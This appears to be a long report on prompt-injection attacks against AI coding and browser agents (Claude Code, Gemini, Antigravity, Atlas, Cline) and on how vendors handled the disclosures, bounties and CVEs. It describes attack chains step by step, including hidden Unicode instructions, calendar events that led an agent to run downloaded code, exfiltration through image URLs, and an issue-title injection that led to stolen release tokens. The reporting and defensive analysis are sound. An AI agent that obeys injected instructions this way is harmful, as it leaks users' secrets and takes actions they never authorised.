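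| Novee: Gemini CLI | 10.0 | Not given | Stopped trusting folders automatically, enforced the list of allowed commands | Advisory and CVE-2026-12537 |
| Novee: Codex workflow | Not given | Not given | Separated the two agents, made the sandbox read-only | None |

### What paying per bypass rewards

Meged told Help Net Security (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, 2026) that each of Anthropic's patches helped him find the next flaw, because the company would "redraw the line around what counted as safe" and he could see from the new line where to look. He does not think the fixes were "inadequate or lazy". Anthropic ran dozens of checks, and each patch closed the hole he had reported.

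Meged objects that a bug bounty prices one finding at a time. A vendor can pay promptly every time and still treat each report as a separate accident, even when the same researcher keeps defeating the same part of the design. Meged says the payment then sends the message "we consider this closed" while the underlying exposure remains. He prefers Google's description of its change, an "Update to the Trust Model", because it places the problem in the design.

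Meged, who works for a company that sells security testing, says vendors are right to pay and that Anthropic treated him well. His account also shows that the rounds made secrets harder to steal. In the first, an attacker could take every secret at once, but by the third, the attacker had to extract a key one character at a time. But the last attack was also the hardest to notice, because it wrote nothing and sent nothing to a server the attacker controlled.

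A vendor can still review its whole design after the second report, but a bounty programme makes it easy not to. A payment of $100 or $1,337 costs far less than a redesign that breaks customers' workflows, and it lets staff mark the task as done. Researchers have a similar incentive to treat flaws one at a time, because three bypasses can earn three payments, whereas a report that the design itself is unsound might earn one or be labelled a known limitation.

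Meged wants the harness to check an action again at the point where it takes effect. In the second round against Anthropic, the harness approved a command because the command only read a file. A different part of the system then published the result without checking whether it was safe to show to strangers. Each decision was reasonable by itself. A second check just before publication could have stopped the leak, whatever command had produced it, but it would not have stopped the model from obeying the stranger.

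Guan's remedy is to give each agent only the tools, secrets and network access its job requires. Anthropic moved in that direction after Meged's first report by restricting the agent to an approved list of commands. That wasn't enough, because Claude Code had a separate built-in list of commands and sites that it approved automatically. A team that had limited its own workflow would still have inherited that list, probably without knowing it existed.

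New products can also bring the problem back. In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* described an attack on GitHub's newly launched Agentic Workflows. A stranger could post an issue in an organisation's public repository and have the agent fetch data from its private repositories. GitHub had by then known for months about the conflict between giving an agent access to secrets and letting it read strangers' text, and had called the problem architectural.

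### What users miss without an identifier

A workflow usually names the version of each tool it runs. Many teams pin each tool to an exact version so that a faulty or malicious update can't change their system overnight, but pinning also keeps fixes from arriving automatically. Teams rely on scanners to warn them when a version they use has a publicly listed flaw.

A team that pinned Claude Code Security Review in September 2025 would have kept running the old version after Anthropic blocked the command Guan had used. The team's scanner would have had no CVE to match, and the team would have had no reason to reread the documentation of a working tool. By contrast, CVE-2026-54316 lets a scanner flag every affected version of Claude Code and identify the fixed version.

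Guan considers this silence the main failure in the companies' response. He says he knows of users on vulnerable versions who may never find out, according to Highload's *Дослідники легко зламали агентів, підключених до GitHub Actions*, a Ukrainian report based on an article in The Register.

An advisory is useful even when users have nothing to install. Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's infrastructure, so users cannot update it, but they might want to replace their keys and search old issues for hidden instructions. Microsoft assigned EchoLeak a CVE even though it had fixed the flaw on its own servers, but its subsidiary GitHub did not assign one to Guan's finding.

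A public warning would have helped even without a complete fix, because teams would have known to remove the agent's keys or stop running it on strangers' text. The CVE Program accepts flaws that have no fix, and vendors can state in a notice that the risk remains. There is still an argument for holding back. The Next Web observes that there is no established framework for disclosing flaws of this kind and that the available mitigations are partial. A CVE also normally names a fixed version. If Anthropic had listed the release that blocked one command, scanners would have marked that release as safe, but Guan believes a reworded attack would have worked on it.

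Guan's findings and Novee's differ partly in substance. Google's advisory concerns two mistakes in ordinary code, and so does Anthropic's CVE. In both cases the vendor could identify the faulty function and the version that fixed it. Guan's attack on Gemini depended more on the model treating a fake heading as genuine, which no version had fixed. This doesn't explain Guan's other two findings, though. Claude Code Security Review ran with unlimited tools, a fault in the harness that Anthropic could have corrected in a numbered release, and Copilot's filter didn't work as GitHub intended.

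Whether a vendor counted a working attack as a flaw also seems to have depended partly on what it had said its product should resist. Anthropic said that it had never designed the review tool to withstand injection, and said much the same about file access in Meged's second round until he showed that he could use it to steal data. GitHub changed its mind about Guan's report after he proved that GitHub had tried to prevent the attack. The rules of bounty programmes often settle in advance which attacks count as flaws.

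Even published advisories are hard to use for tracking prompt injection. They list the affected package, versions and severity in machine-readable fields, but a study of 295 GitHub advisories found no such field showing that a language model was involved. The title of Google's advisory, for example, mentions workspace trust and lists of allowed tools but not prompt injection. A team can look up every advisory for Gemini CLI, but it has to read the descriptions one at a time, as Ma and colleagues did, to find every flaw that an injected instruction could trigger across all the tools it uses.

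## Reports closed as expected behaviour: Claude Desktop Extensions, Gemini and Antigravity

GitHub closed Aonan Guan's report as a known issue and reopened it only after he found evidence in the product's code. Anthropic and Google have also closed reports of working attacks without promising a fix. They replied that the product had behaved as designed or that the user had accepted the risk, and they seldom disputed what the researchers had shown.

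### A calendar event that ran code

Claude Desktop is Anthropic's chat program for personal computers, and extensions connect it to other software. Each extension is a Model Context Protocol tool server, packed into one file that the user installs with a click from Anthropic's marketplace. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published by the security company LayerX in February 2026, points out that these extensions, unlike those for the Chrome browser, run without a sandbox. They can therefore read files, use stored passwords and run commands with the user's full privileges.

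The attack combined a connection to Google Calendar with an extension that runs commands. The researchers created an event called "Task Management" whose description contained instructions to download code from a public repository and run it. They then asked Claude to check their latest events and "take care of it". Claude downloaded and ran the code. The instructions were visible and used no special wording.

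Like EchoLeak, this attack begins when the user asks the agent for something, although LayerX calls it zero-click. The user's wording matters more here, because "take care of it" can mean either sorting out the schedule or doing what the event describes. LayerX reasonably argues that a human assistant would take it to mean sorting out the schedule. RETA and CaMeL also struggle with such requests, because the right actions depend on text that the user hasn't checked.

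Anthropic declined to change anything, saying the flaw "falls outside our current threat model" because users choose the servers they run and grant them permissions (Infosecurity Magazine, *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*). A spokesperson added that the victim must have installed the tools on purpose and allowed them to run without prompts. LayerX says no confirmation prompt appeared. Both statements can be true if the researchers had already switched the prompts off, but then the attack endangers fewer people than LayerX's account suggests. LayerX counts more than 10,000 active users of 50 affected extensions but doesn't say how many had both a calendar connection and a command-running tool already allowed to run without prompts.

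Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, scored the flaw 10.0 out of 10. Google itself published the same score in its advisory for Gemini CLI, along with a fixed version. Anthropic had not changed its position when Infosecurity Magazine updated its article on 10 February.

### Text that Gemini reads and the user cannot see

Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, includes "tag" characters that mirror ordinary letters but normally display as nothing. A language model may still process text hidden this way. The security company FireTail tested this trick, known as ASCII smuggling, on several assistants in 2025.

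*ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by the researcher vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation whose visible title is "Meeting". Because of hidden text, Gemini, which can read a user's Google calendar and email, gave the title as "Meeting. It is optional." Hidden text could also replace the description, the meeting link and the organiser's name, and one test invitation appeared to come from Barack Obama. The attack didn't require the victim to accept the invitation. Cybersecurity News describes a similar risk for shopping sites, where a hidden sentence in a product review could put a link to a fraudulent shop into an AI summary.

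FireTail reported this attack to Google on 18 September 2025 and received a "no action" response. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning it works by deceiving a person. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* takes this to mean that responsibility falls on the user.

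Google's position on the calendar demonstration had some merit. Gemini repeated a false organiser and a false link, but it did not send or delete anything, and the user still had to believe what it said. Google also says that Gemini removes suspicious links from its answers and can ask for confirmation before a risky step such as deleting a calendar event. But Google was asking users to notice a deception that its own calendar did not display. A user who checked Gemini's answer against the invitation would see an ordinary invitation.

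The hidden characters are also much easier to deal with than prompt injection in general, because ordinary code can delete them before the model reads anything, whatever message they spell. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to do this in FireTail's tests, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. An attacker could still write visible instructions, but the companies behind ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude evidently thought it worthwhile to remove this way of hiding them.

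Google's description of the harm fitted its newer products less well. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes Johann Rehberger's November 2025 tests of a coding agent that uses Gemini. He put instructions invisible to a human reviewer in a source file, and the agent followed them and ran a command to download and start a malicious program. The attack didn't require deceiving anyone, because the agent acted by itself. Rehberger says he first reported the weakness when Google's assistant was still called Bard, and that Google had never addressed it in the model or its API. Every product built on Gemini therefore had to deal with it separately.

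A later test gives weaker evidence about Gemini. For *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026), FireTail hid commands inside emoji using a different set of invisible characters. Gemini detected the characters but could not decode them until the testers explained the code in the visible part of the prompt, and then it followed the commands. Grok did so on a second attempt, while ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant did not. An outside attacker would also have to get the visible explanation to the model, and a filter or an attentive reader might spot it. FireTail sells software that looks for such characters in logs.

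### Antigravity's list of known issues

The coding agent in Rehberger's tests was Antigravity, an editor that Google released on 18 November 2025. Its agents write software, run commands and check their work in a browser. Researchers began reporting attacks almost immediately, and Google published a page of known issues, where it acknowledged that text in a file or web page could lead the agent to leak data or run commands.

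PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* gives an example of the first problem. A programmer asks the agent to follow an online guide to connecting a program to an Oracle product. The guide contains instructions in one-point type halfway down, and the agent follows them. It collects passwords and pieces of the programmer's code, writes them into a web address and has a second agent open that address in the browser.

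Two default settings should have prevented this. The first stopped the agent's file reader from opening the password file, because the programmer had listed it among the files to keep out of the shared project. The agent then printed the file with a terminal command, which the setting did not cover. The second limited the browser to approved sites, but Google's default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and record every request made to it. This version of the attack needed the optional browser tools, although PromptArmor found three other leaks that did not.

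Nobody knows how to stop the model from following the instructions in the guide, but the other two faults were in ordinary code and settings. Engineers could have fixed them by extending the file restriction to the terminal and removing one site from a list. A known-issues entry broad enough to cover the whole attack also covers these two fixable faults.

PromptArmor published without telling Google first because Google had already said it knew about the risk of data theft, so Google didn't get the private warning that vendors normally want. Google might have treated the report as new, since the known-issues page excluded Antigravity's browser agent.

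Some of Antigravity's flaws were older than the product. Google had paid about $2.4 billion to license the code of another editor, Windsurf. Rehberger had reported leaks to Windsurf's makers in May 2025, and two of them, one through a page-fetching tool and one through images in the chat, still worked in Antigravity. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) quotes another researcher, p1njc70r, who said that Google had flagged his report of the image leak as "intended behavior". But the known-issues page said that Google was working on fixes.

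Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, got a similarly mixed answer. Its *Forced Descent* (2025) describes a project folder containing a file of rules for the agent. When the user sent any message, the agent followed the rules and overwrote one of Antigravity's global settings files. A program chosen by the attacker then ran every time Antigravity started, even after the user had uninstalled and reinstalled it. The user had to mark the folder as trusted first, but the agent would not work in an untrusted folder.

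Google closed Mindgard's report after 48 hours as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", saying it already knew about the issue. Mindgard disagreed, because Google's entry on running commands applied only when the user had left automatic execution on, and Mindgard's attack worked with it off. In that entry, Google asked researchers to report such attacks. Mindgard also said the attack was not prompt injection, because Antigravity treats the rules file as a proper source of instructions. On 25 November, Mindgard noticed that Google had widened its other entry, on data theft, from leaks through formatted text to leaks by "multiple vectors". Late that day, after Mindgard had published its account, Google's team wrote to it on the reopened ticket that it had filed a bug with the product team.

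Google did fix some flaws reported later. According to CyberScoop, it patched an attack on Antigravity's Secure Mode within eight weeks of a January 2026 report from Pillar Security, and paid a bounty. Data theft through images remained possible for longer. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026), published on 17 June 2026, seven months after the first reports, describes an attack that used it. Odson and Morris hid instructions in a web page's title, written as the log of a failed software build with steps for repairing it. When the user told the agent to follow the page's instructions, it read a key from the computer's settings and displayed an image whose address contained the key.

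Antigravity first asked the user to approve generating a "visual debug token", but it showed neither the command nor the destination, so the user agreed. Five days after publication, Google released a version with some security fixes for the agent. In strict mode, the agent now asks for confirmation before opening certain sensitive folders, according to a reply to Erick_Joseph in the Google developer forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?* That would not stop the agent from loading an image with a key in its address.

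Odson and Morris write that there is "no single line of code to patch", whereas Rehberger had called the necessary changes "relatively simple bug fixes". They were talking about different parts of the problem. Rehberger wanted Google to require people to approve the use of outside tools and to turn off automatic commands by default. Those changes would not stop the model from confusing content with instructions, which Odson and Morris identified as the cause of their attack. But Odson and Morris also recommended that an approval request show the actual command and destination, which is an ordinary engineering task.

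### Attacks on Claude and Atlas that stayed unpatched

Zenity reported its attacks on browser agents to two of the affected vendors more than half a year before showing them at Black Hat in August 2026. Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists the products as Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft Edge. Zenity calls the technique "Intent Collision" because instructions planted in ordinary content redirect an agent already working on a user's request.

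SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes attacks on Atlas and Claude. For Atlas, Zenity planted a comment under a post on X. When a user asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the post, the comment sent the agent to the attacker's page instead. The agent then opened WhatsApp in the browser and sent phishing messages to all the user's contacts. The attack on Claude began with an email containing invisible text. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the agent loaded what looked like a harmless code package from the attacker's server. The package ran inside the user's logged-in session and copied the inbox. The agent's access to emailed codes also let the attacker take over the user's Slack and X accounts.

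Zenity reported the Claude attacks in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic classified them as "informative", a label bounty programmes use for reports that are useful but don't need immediate action. OpenAI received the Atlas report in January and acknowledged it. SecurityWeek said that both sets of attacks were unpatched at publication and that Atlas had no easy patch, because the attack relied on the agent's core function.

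OpenAI withdrew Atlas within days of the talk, but the withdrawal did not fix the agent, which moved to the ChatGPT desktop app. Anthropic still sells Claude in Chrome and has not announced a fix for Zenity's attacks since SecurityWeek's report. Anthropic's newer models resist injections much better, but they may or may not stop this particular attack chain.

### Which injections earn a bounty

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that require a fix, from abuse risks, which are ways of misusing a feature and are often inherent to it. Google responds to an abuse risk by adding protections that limit misuse while keeping the feature. Under these rules, much of prompt injection could be an abuse risk, which Google can accept as genuine without promising to remove it.

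Either kind can earn money under Google's bounty for AI products if the attack does enough harm. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two qualifying examples: an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to an attacker. SecurityWeek reports top payments of $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. Getting the model to follow an attacker's instructions is not enough by itself. FireTail's calendar attack changed only Gemini's responses, so it would probably not qualify.

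The theft of a programmer's passwords through Antigravity ought to pass it. Such reports still earn nothing because, as Google told Mindgard, only first reports of technical vulnerabilities are in scope. Most bounty programmes don't pay twice for one flaw, and that rule works well when the flaw is a mistake in a particular function. But an entry for data theft by "multiple vectors" can cover attacks that nobody has yet discovered. A researcher who finds a new and easily fixed leak may therefore get the same answer as one who has reworded an old injection.

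Reports get more attention when an attack bypasses a security setting. Google's page invited reports of commands that ran with automatic execution off, and Google paid for Pillar's report of an attack that worked in Secure Mode, which users turn on to prevent such attacks. In these cases the attacker crossed a limit that the user had set, and engineers can test whether that limit holds after a repair without deciding how often a model may be fooled.

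Anthropic applied much the same test to LayerX's report and reached the opposite result, because the user had already given the extension permission to run commands. Its handling of Claude Code is harder to reconcile with this. The company acted on Elad Meged's file-reading report once he had demonstrated data theft, but Zenity also demonstrated data theft and its report was labelled "informative". A possible explanation is that the owner of a browser agent deliberately logged in to the accounts it uses, whereas the maintainers of a GitHub project never meant to give strangers its keys. But users of Claude in Chrome presumably did not mean to give strangers access to their email either.

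### Whether the user agreed to the risk

Anthropic's spokesperson compared installing an extension with installing any other third-party software, which is the best argument for declining LayerX's report. A program with full privileges can delete every file on a computer, and nobody calls that a flaw in the operating system. Some people want an agent that runs commands without asking, and they chose to turn off the approval prompts Anthropic offered. If every harmful use of a permission counted as a vulnerability, the vendor could resolve such reports only by withdrawing the permission from everyone.

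Vendors also have to consider whether a report gives engineers something specific to fix. Engineers can correct a file reader that ignores a setting, but a report that a model followed one more oddly worded email gives them nothing specific to change, and they may already be working on the general problem. Checking such reports is slow because the attacks don't work every time. An attack that works one time in ten takes 29 runs to check. At five minutes a run, that is nearly two and a half hours, and a hundred such reports would occupy one person for about six weeks. This leaves staff less time for flaws with a definite repair, like the one in Gemini CLI.

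The comparison with ordinary software fails, though, when hostile instructions arrive after installation. When people install a program, they decide whether to trust its publisher, and the program then does what the publisher wrote. The command-running extension in LayerX's test wasn't malicious and worked as intended. The hostile instructions came from a stranger's calendar event, so even a careful check at installation wouldn't have revealed them.

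Users also approve tools one at a time. A calendar connection looks harmless, and a programmer may reasonably want a tool that runs commands, but combining them is dangerous because text from the calendar can reach the command tool. Someone who installs ten tools makes ten decisions, but data can pass between 45 pairs of tools. Claude Desktop chooses which tools to combine, so Anthropic is better placed than the user to add a rule, such as requiring fresh approval for commands once the agent has read text from outside. Such a rule would restrict people who had deliberately turned approvals off. It would also depend on users reading the request, and most of the developers in Anthropic's own study approved a plainly dangerous command.

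Google's users had made even less of a choice. Antigravity's recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for approval, and PromptArmor accepted them during installation by clicking "next". The product warned new users about data theft, but the warning is weak evidence that they consented to the risk, because the rest of the product encouraged them to ignore it. The agent was useless in a folder they had not marked as trusted, and Google promoted a screen for running several agents in the background, where nobody would be watching each one.

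Paz wants AI companies to adopt "shared responsibility", a phrase from cloud computing, where the provider and the customer each know which layers of security they must look after. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) describes the same dispute among security managers, who accepted LayerX's facts but disagreed about whether the vendor should ship a safe product or the customer should change the settings. A published division of duties would at least tell customers what they had to do, but it would not help with an invisible character in a calendar invitation, which they can neither see nor remove from Gemini's input.

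## Cline: an unanswered report and the attack that followed

On 1 January 2026, Adnan Khan reported a serious flaw in the software project behind the coding agent Cline. Unlike the researchers whose reports Anthropic and Google closed, he received only a ticket number until he published the flaw 39 days later. By then, someone else had tried the same attack. Cline removed the flaw within half an hour of Khan's post. Eight days later, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline's software, using a key that the company believed it had revoked.

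### How an issue title could reach the release keys

Cline is open source. Programmers use it as a code editor extension or as a separate command-line program, Cline CLI, which they install from npm, a public registry of software packages. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a GitHub workflow that started Claude whenever anyone opened an issue. The workflow put the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt and allowed Claude to run commands.

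Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that an issue title written like an error message could get Claude to install a package before it continued sorting the issue. A package can include a script that runs during installation, so the attacker's code ran without Claude reading it. The attack worked every time in Khan's tests on a copy of the repository.

The bot could read the project's code and write on issues, and its only valuable secret was its API key for Claude. But GitHub keeps a cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time, and Cline's nightly release workflow shared that cache with the bot. An attacker couldn't overwrite files in the cache, but could fill it with junk until GitHub deleted the old files, and put altered ones in their place. The nightly workflow would then run the altered files while it held the tokens for publishing Cline. Replacing files this way had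 become much easier in November 2025, when GitHub began deleting old files immediately instead of once a day.

The tokens for nightly releases, which are test versions, could also publish ordinary releases. The two stores that distribute the editor extension tie a token to the publisher rather than to one product, and on npm Cline used a single package for both kinds of release.

### From the new workflow to the unauthorised release

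Cline published its account on 24 February, in Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026). Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) is the source for some of the January events. Bargury investigated with the help of an AI tool and recovered deleted activity from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting workflow | Khan, Rizwan |
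| 1 January 2026 | Khan files a private report on GitHub and emails Cline's security address | Khan |
| 8 January | Khan emails a Cline developer | Khan |
| 18 January | Khan messages Cline's chief executive on X | Khan |
| 28 January, 03:51 UTC | An account named glthub-actions opens an issue on Cline's repository with an injection in the title | Bargury |
| 31 January to 3 February | Several nightly release runs fail in an unusual way | Khan |
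| 7 February | Khan emails Cline again and gets a ticket number | Khan |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the workflow and starts replacing its keys | Khan, Rizwan |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials; Khan passes this on to Cline | Khan |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every old publishing token | Khan |
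| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone publishes Cline CLI 2.3.0 with the old npm token | Rizwan |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0, and marks 2.3.0 as withdrawn seven minutes later | Khan |

Version 2.3.0 contained the same program as the previous version, plus one line that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in the eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, and Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

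OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the advisory, rates the severity as low. Bargury thinks it should have the highest possible rating. A low rating fits what this release did to the people who installed it, but whoever held the token could have replaced that line with any other command. The editor extension, which has about five million installs, was not affected because Cline had properly replaced its tokens on 9 February.

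### What is known about the attacker's route

Cline has confirmed that the person behind the release used the npm token it had failed to revoke. How that person got the token is less certain. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done through the issue-sorting bot but does not say that this attacker did it. Khan calls the bot the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. The AI Incident Database says only that the actor "reportedly" exploited the bot.

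The evidence for that route is circumstantial but fairly strong. The title of the 28 January issue closely followed wording from Khan's tests, and it directed Claude to install a package that would download and run another script. Three days later the nightly runs began failing in a pattern that Khan recognised from Cacheract, a tool he had written to demonstrate attacks on GitHub's cache. The anonymous message about working credentials arrived on 10 February, and its claim proved correct for npm.

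Bargury attributes the whole chain to glthub-actions with "high confidence". But he could not recover the scripts that the account's package would have run, and no public record shows the token leaving Cline's systems or ties the account to the anonymous message. One person may have stolen the token and another used it.

The order of events matters for judging Khan's decision to publish. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after he disclosed it. The release came eight days after the disclosure, but Cline had already deleted the vulnerable workflow, so anyone who stole the token through the bot almost certainly did so earlier. The injection on 28 January came 12 days before Khan's post.

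Khan may still have helped the attacker by accident. He had tested the flaw on a public copy of Cline's repository, where anyone could read his test issues from 2 January. Bargury thinks glthub-actions found the method there. If so, Cline's silence left a working attack public for almost four weeks, although Khan could have reduced that risk by making the copy private.

The attacker's purpose is also unknown. Bargury points out that the same account had tried a different attack on a test repository where the software company New Relic invites researchers to look for flaws. He takes this and the harmless program in the release as signs that the attacker was a bug hunter giving a demonstration.

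### What Cline could have fixed

Claude treated an issue title as an instruction, and nobody knows how to guarantee that a model won't do this. The other failures were ordinary engineering and management problems with known remedies.

Khan tried GitHub's private reporting feature, the address on Cline's security page, a developer's email and the chief executive's account on X, but could not get anyone to deal with his report. Mindgard had already warned Cline about injection in August 2025, when it reported a flaw in the agent itself that *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025) describes. Cline told Khan that its response time was "unacceptable", but in their accounts neither Khan nor Cline explains whether anyone had read his report and set it aside or nobody had opened it. Engineering difficulty cannot explain the delay. Microsoft needed months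 to change several connected services after EchoLeak, whereas Cline only had to delete a workflow, and did so in half an hour.

The bot also had far more access than its job required. An agent that sorts issues needs only to read them, look at some code, and add a label or a comment, and Khan recommended limiting Claude to those actions. Rizwan agrees, writing that command access for such a bot is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports that Anthropic's own example workflow for sorting issues also let any GitHub user start the agent, though there is no evidence that Cline copied it.

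When Cline replaced its keys, it deleted the wrong npm token. Staff then checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but that page did not display the exposed one. Khan's message of 10 February gave them a specific reason to look again. Cline replied the next day that it had finished replacing its keys and checked every release since December, and that users did not need to do anything. The check of past releases was sound, as far as anyone knows, but it could not show whether an outsider still held a key.

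Cline could have prevented the release at several points without making Claude any harder to fool. If it had deleted the workflow at any time in the 27 days after Khan's report, the issue of 28 January would not have reached a bot. Revoking the right token on 9 February would also have prevented the release, because the stolen token would no longer have worked.

Cline has since removed the bot and says any replacement will have read-only access. Its release workflows no longer use the cache. It now publishes to npm with credentials issued for a single run, so there is no long-lived token to steal. Staff must also test that old credentials have stopped working. In late February, Cline was still setting up a formal process, with deadlines, for handling reports.

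### How common such attacks are

Researchers have tried to find out how many other cases like Cline there are, but they count different things. Hostile text is an instruction placed where an agent might read it. It becomes an attempt when an agent the attacker is targeting reads it, and it counts as harm only if the agent obeys and something bad results. Three surveys published in 2026 mostly measured hostile text.

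*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public web archive from October 2025, for 3,963 typical injection phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. A review of the matches confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had placed four-fifths of the injections on their own sites.

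Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387. Few of these resemble the attacks on Copilot or Cline. The most common injection tells the AI to return random numbers. About 4,100 try to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 try to reveal which visitors are bots. The researchers see most of this as a conflict between website owners and the companies that collect their content. Only 13 injections try to steal information, and nine of those ask only for the AI's own standing instructions. Another 157 contain destructive commands, such as one to delete a database.

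The team also gave 100 of the injections to 13 models that were summarising the pages. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was invisible to human readers. These were laboratory runs and the models had no tools, so the results don't show whether any real agent followed the instructions or what it did next.

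Google searched monthly editions of the same archive, used Gemini to sort the matches by intent, and had people check the results. Its April 2026 report describes pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and a small number of attempts at theft or destruction that looked like experiments. Google found no significant use of the more advanced techniques researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, and a rise from 50 pages to 66 would produce the same percentage. Google, too, was counting hostile text. Help Net Security covered this report and one from the company Forcepoint under the headline *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which is stronger than Google's evidence supports.

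Both searches would probably miss the attacks that have worried companies most. The EchoLeak email contained none of the usual phrases and sat in a private mailbox. The issue title that targeted Cline's bot was up for about five minutes before its author closed the issue and renamed it "user error". An attacker targeting a particular victim has no reason to leave the text on a public page for months, but a publisher who wants to annoy scrapers does. Two-thirds of the archived pages that Khodayari and colleagues studied already contained their injections a year earlier.

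Ox Security, which sells software security, examined a different entry point. Between July and October 2026 it analysed 542,207 open-source components, including ordinary packages, Model Context Protocol servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the servers Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or hostile instructions in a tool's description, while 16% ran code on installation or loading. For flagged skills the figures were 26% and zero. The magazine does not say how many components were flagged, so these percentages don't show how many of the 542,207 were hostile. Ox also found instructions to send data out in 44% of skills, more than it classed as containing injections, so it apparently counts some of those instructions separately.

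Publishing a malicious skill is closer to an attempted attack than putting an instruction on a web page, because people install skills for their agents to follow. But Ox counted components by what they contained and didn't measure whether they harmed anyone. Download figures are somewhat better evidence of harm. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials, and that one family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads. Although the headline refers to victims, the number of people who lost anything is unknown.

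None of these sources measures losses, and advisories don't supply the missing figures. The advisory for Cline CLI 2.3.0 gives a compromised token as the cause and does not mention prompt injection.

### Whether few losses justify waiting

Given this evidence, a company might decide to wait. Researchers apparently found the Copilot flaws before criminals did, thieves have left few traces on the open web, and Cline's attacker installed a harmless program. Suppose the company believes its agent has a one in 500 chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $2,000 a year. A filter that halves the risk saves $1,000 a year, so it isn't worth buying for $20,000, even before counting the legitimate tasks it would block. Every company accepts some risks on this basis, because removing them all would leave nothing to spend on its product.

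Google thinks attackers have been making a similar calculation. Injection used to be awkward, and an agent that followed injected instructions often couldn't carry out the harmful action reliably. Google expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. A low rate of past attacks is a poor guide to the next few years because the rate depends on how much a successful attack is worth.

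The calculation also depends on a probability that few companies can know. A company that has run ten agents for two years without a loss has 20 agent-years of experience. At 95% confidence, that record is consistent with a yearly risk of up to about 14% per agent. The expected loss could then be $140,000 per agent instead of $2,000, and the filter would be well worth its price. This estimate also assumes that the company would have noticed a theft.

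Johann Rehberger, who found several of the flaws in Copilot and Antigravity, argues that the industry no longer treats the question as open. He calls its behaviour "normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. NASA had seen damage to the seals of its booster rockets on earlier flights, but its staff came to accept the damage because those shuttles returned safely. Rehberger sees the same drift in the use of AI agents. People know that a model's output is unreliable, but they take the lack of a disaster as evidence of safety and remove another check.

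The two positions are closer than they seem. A company can knowingly spend little on a rare harm while still estimating the risk and revising that estimate. Rehberger criticizes people who no longer estimate the risk. Both kinds of company look the same from outside until something goes wrong, so his account is hard to test.

Cline's conduct doesn't fit either position well. Its bot had been running for only 38 days when the injection arrived, too short a time for a run of good luck to have made anyone careless. The company doesn't appear to have weighed the effort of a repair against the risk either, since the repair took half an hour and it didn't try to defend the bot afterwards. The simplest reading is that nobody responsible was handling security reports. Some vendors may study a report and decline to act because losses are few, but that explains little about a company that never replied.

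Even a company with good reasons to spend little has to notice when attacks begin. An issue on Cline's own repository had an injection in its title, and several release runs later failed. Khan, an outsider who occasionally checked the project's public logs, recognised the failures as signs of an attack. Cline has not reported noticing the issue or the failed runs before he published.

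## European product law: who pays when an agent is hijacked

A company deciding whether to buy a filter counts the losses it expects to bear itself. When someone hijacks an agent, much of the loss falls on the vendor's customers and the people whose data those customers hold, while the vendor keeps the revenue from an early release. Two European Union laws try to change this. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for software sold in the EU, and the revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, which now include software.

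### Why a vendor may spend too little

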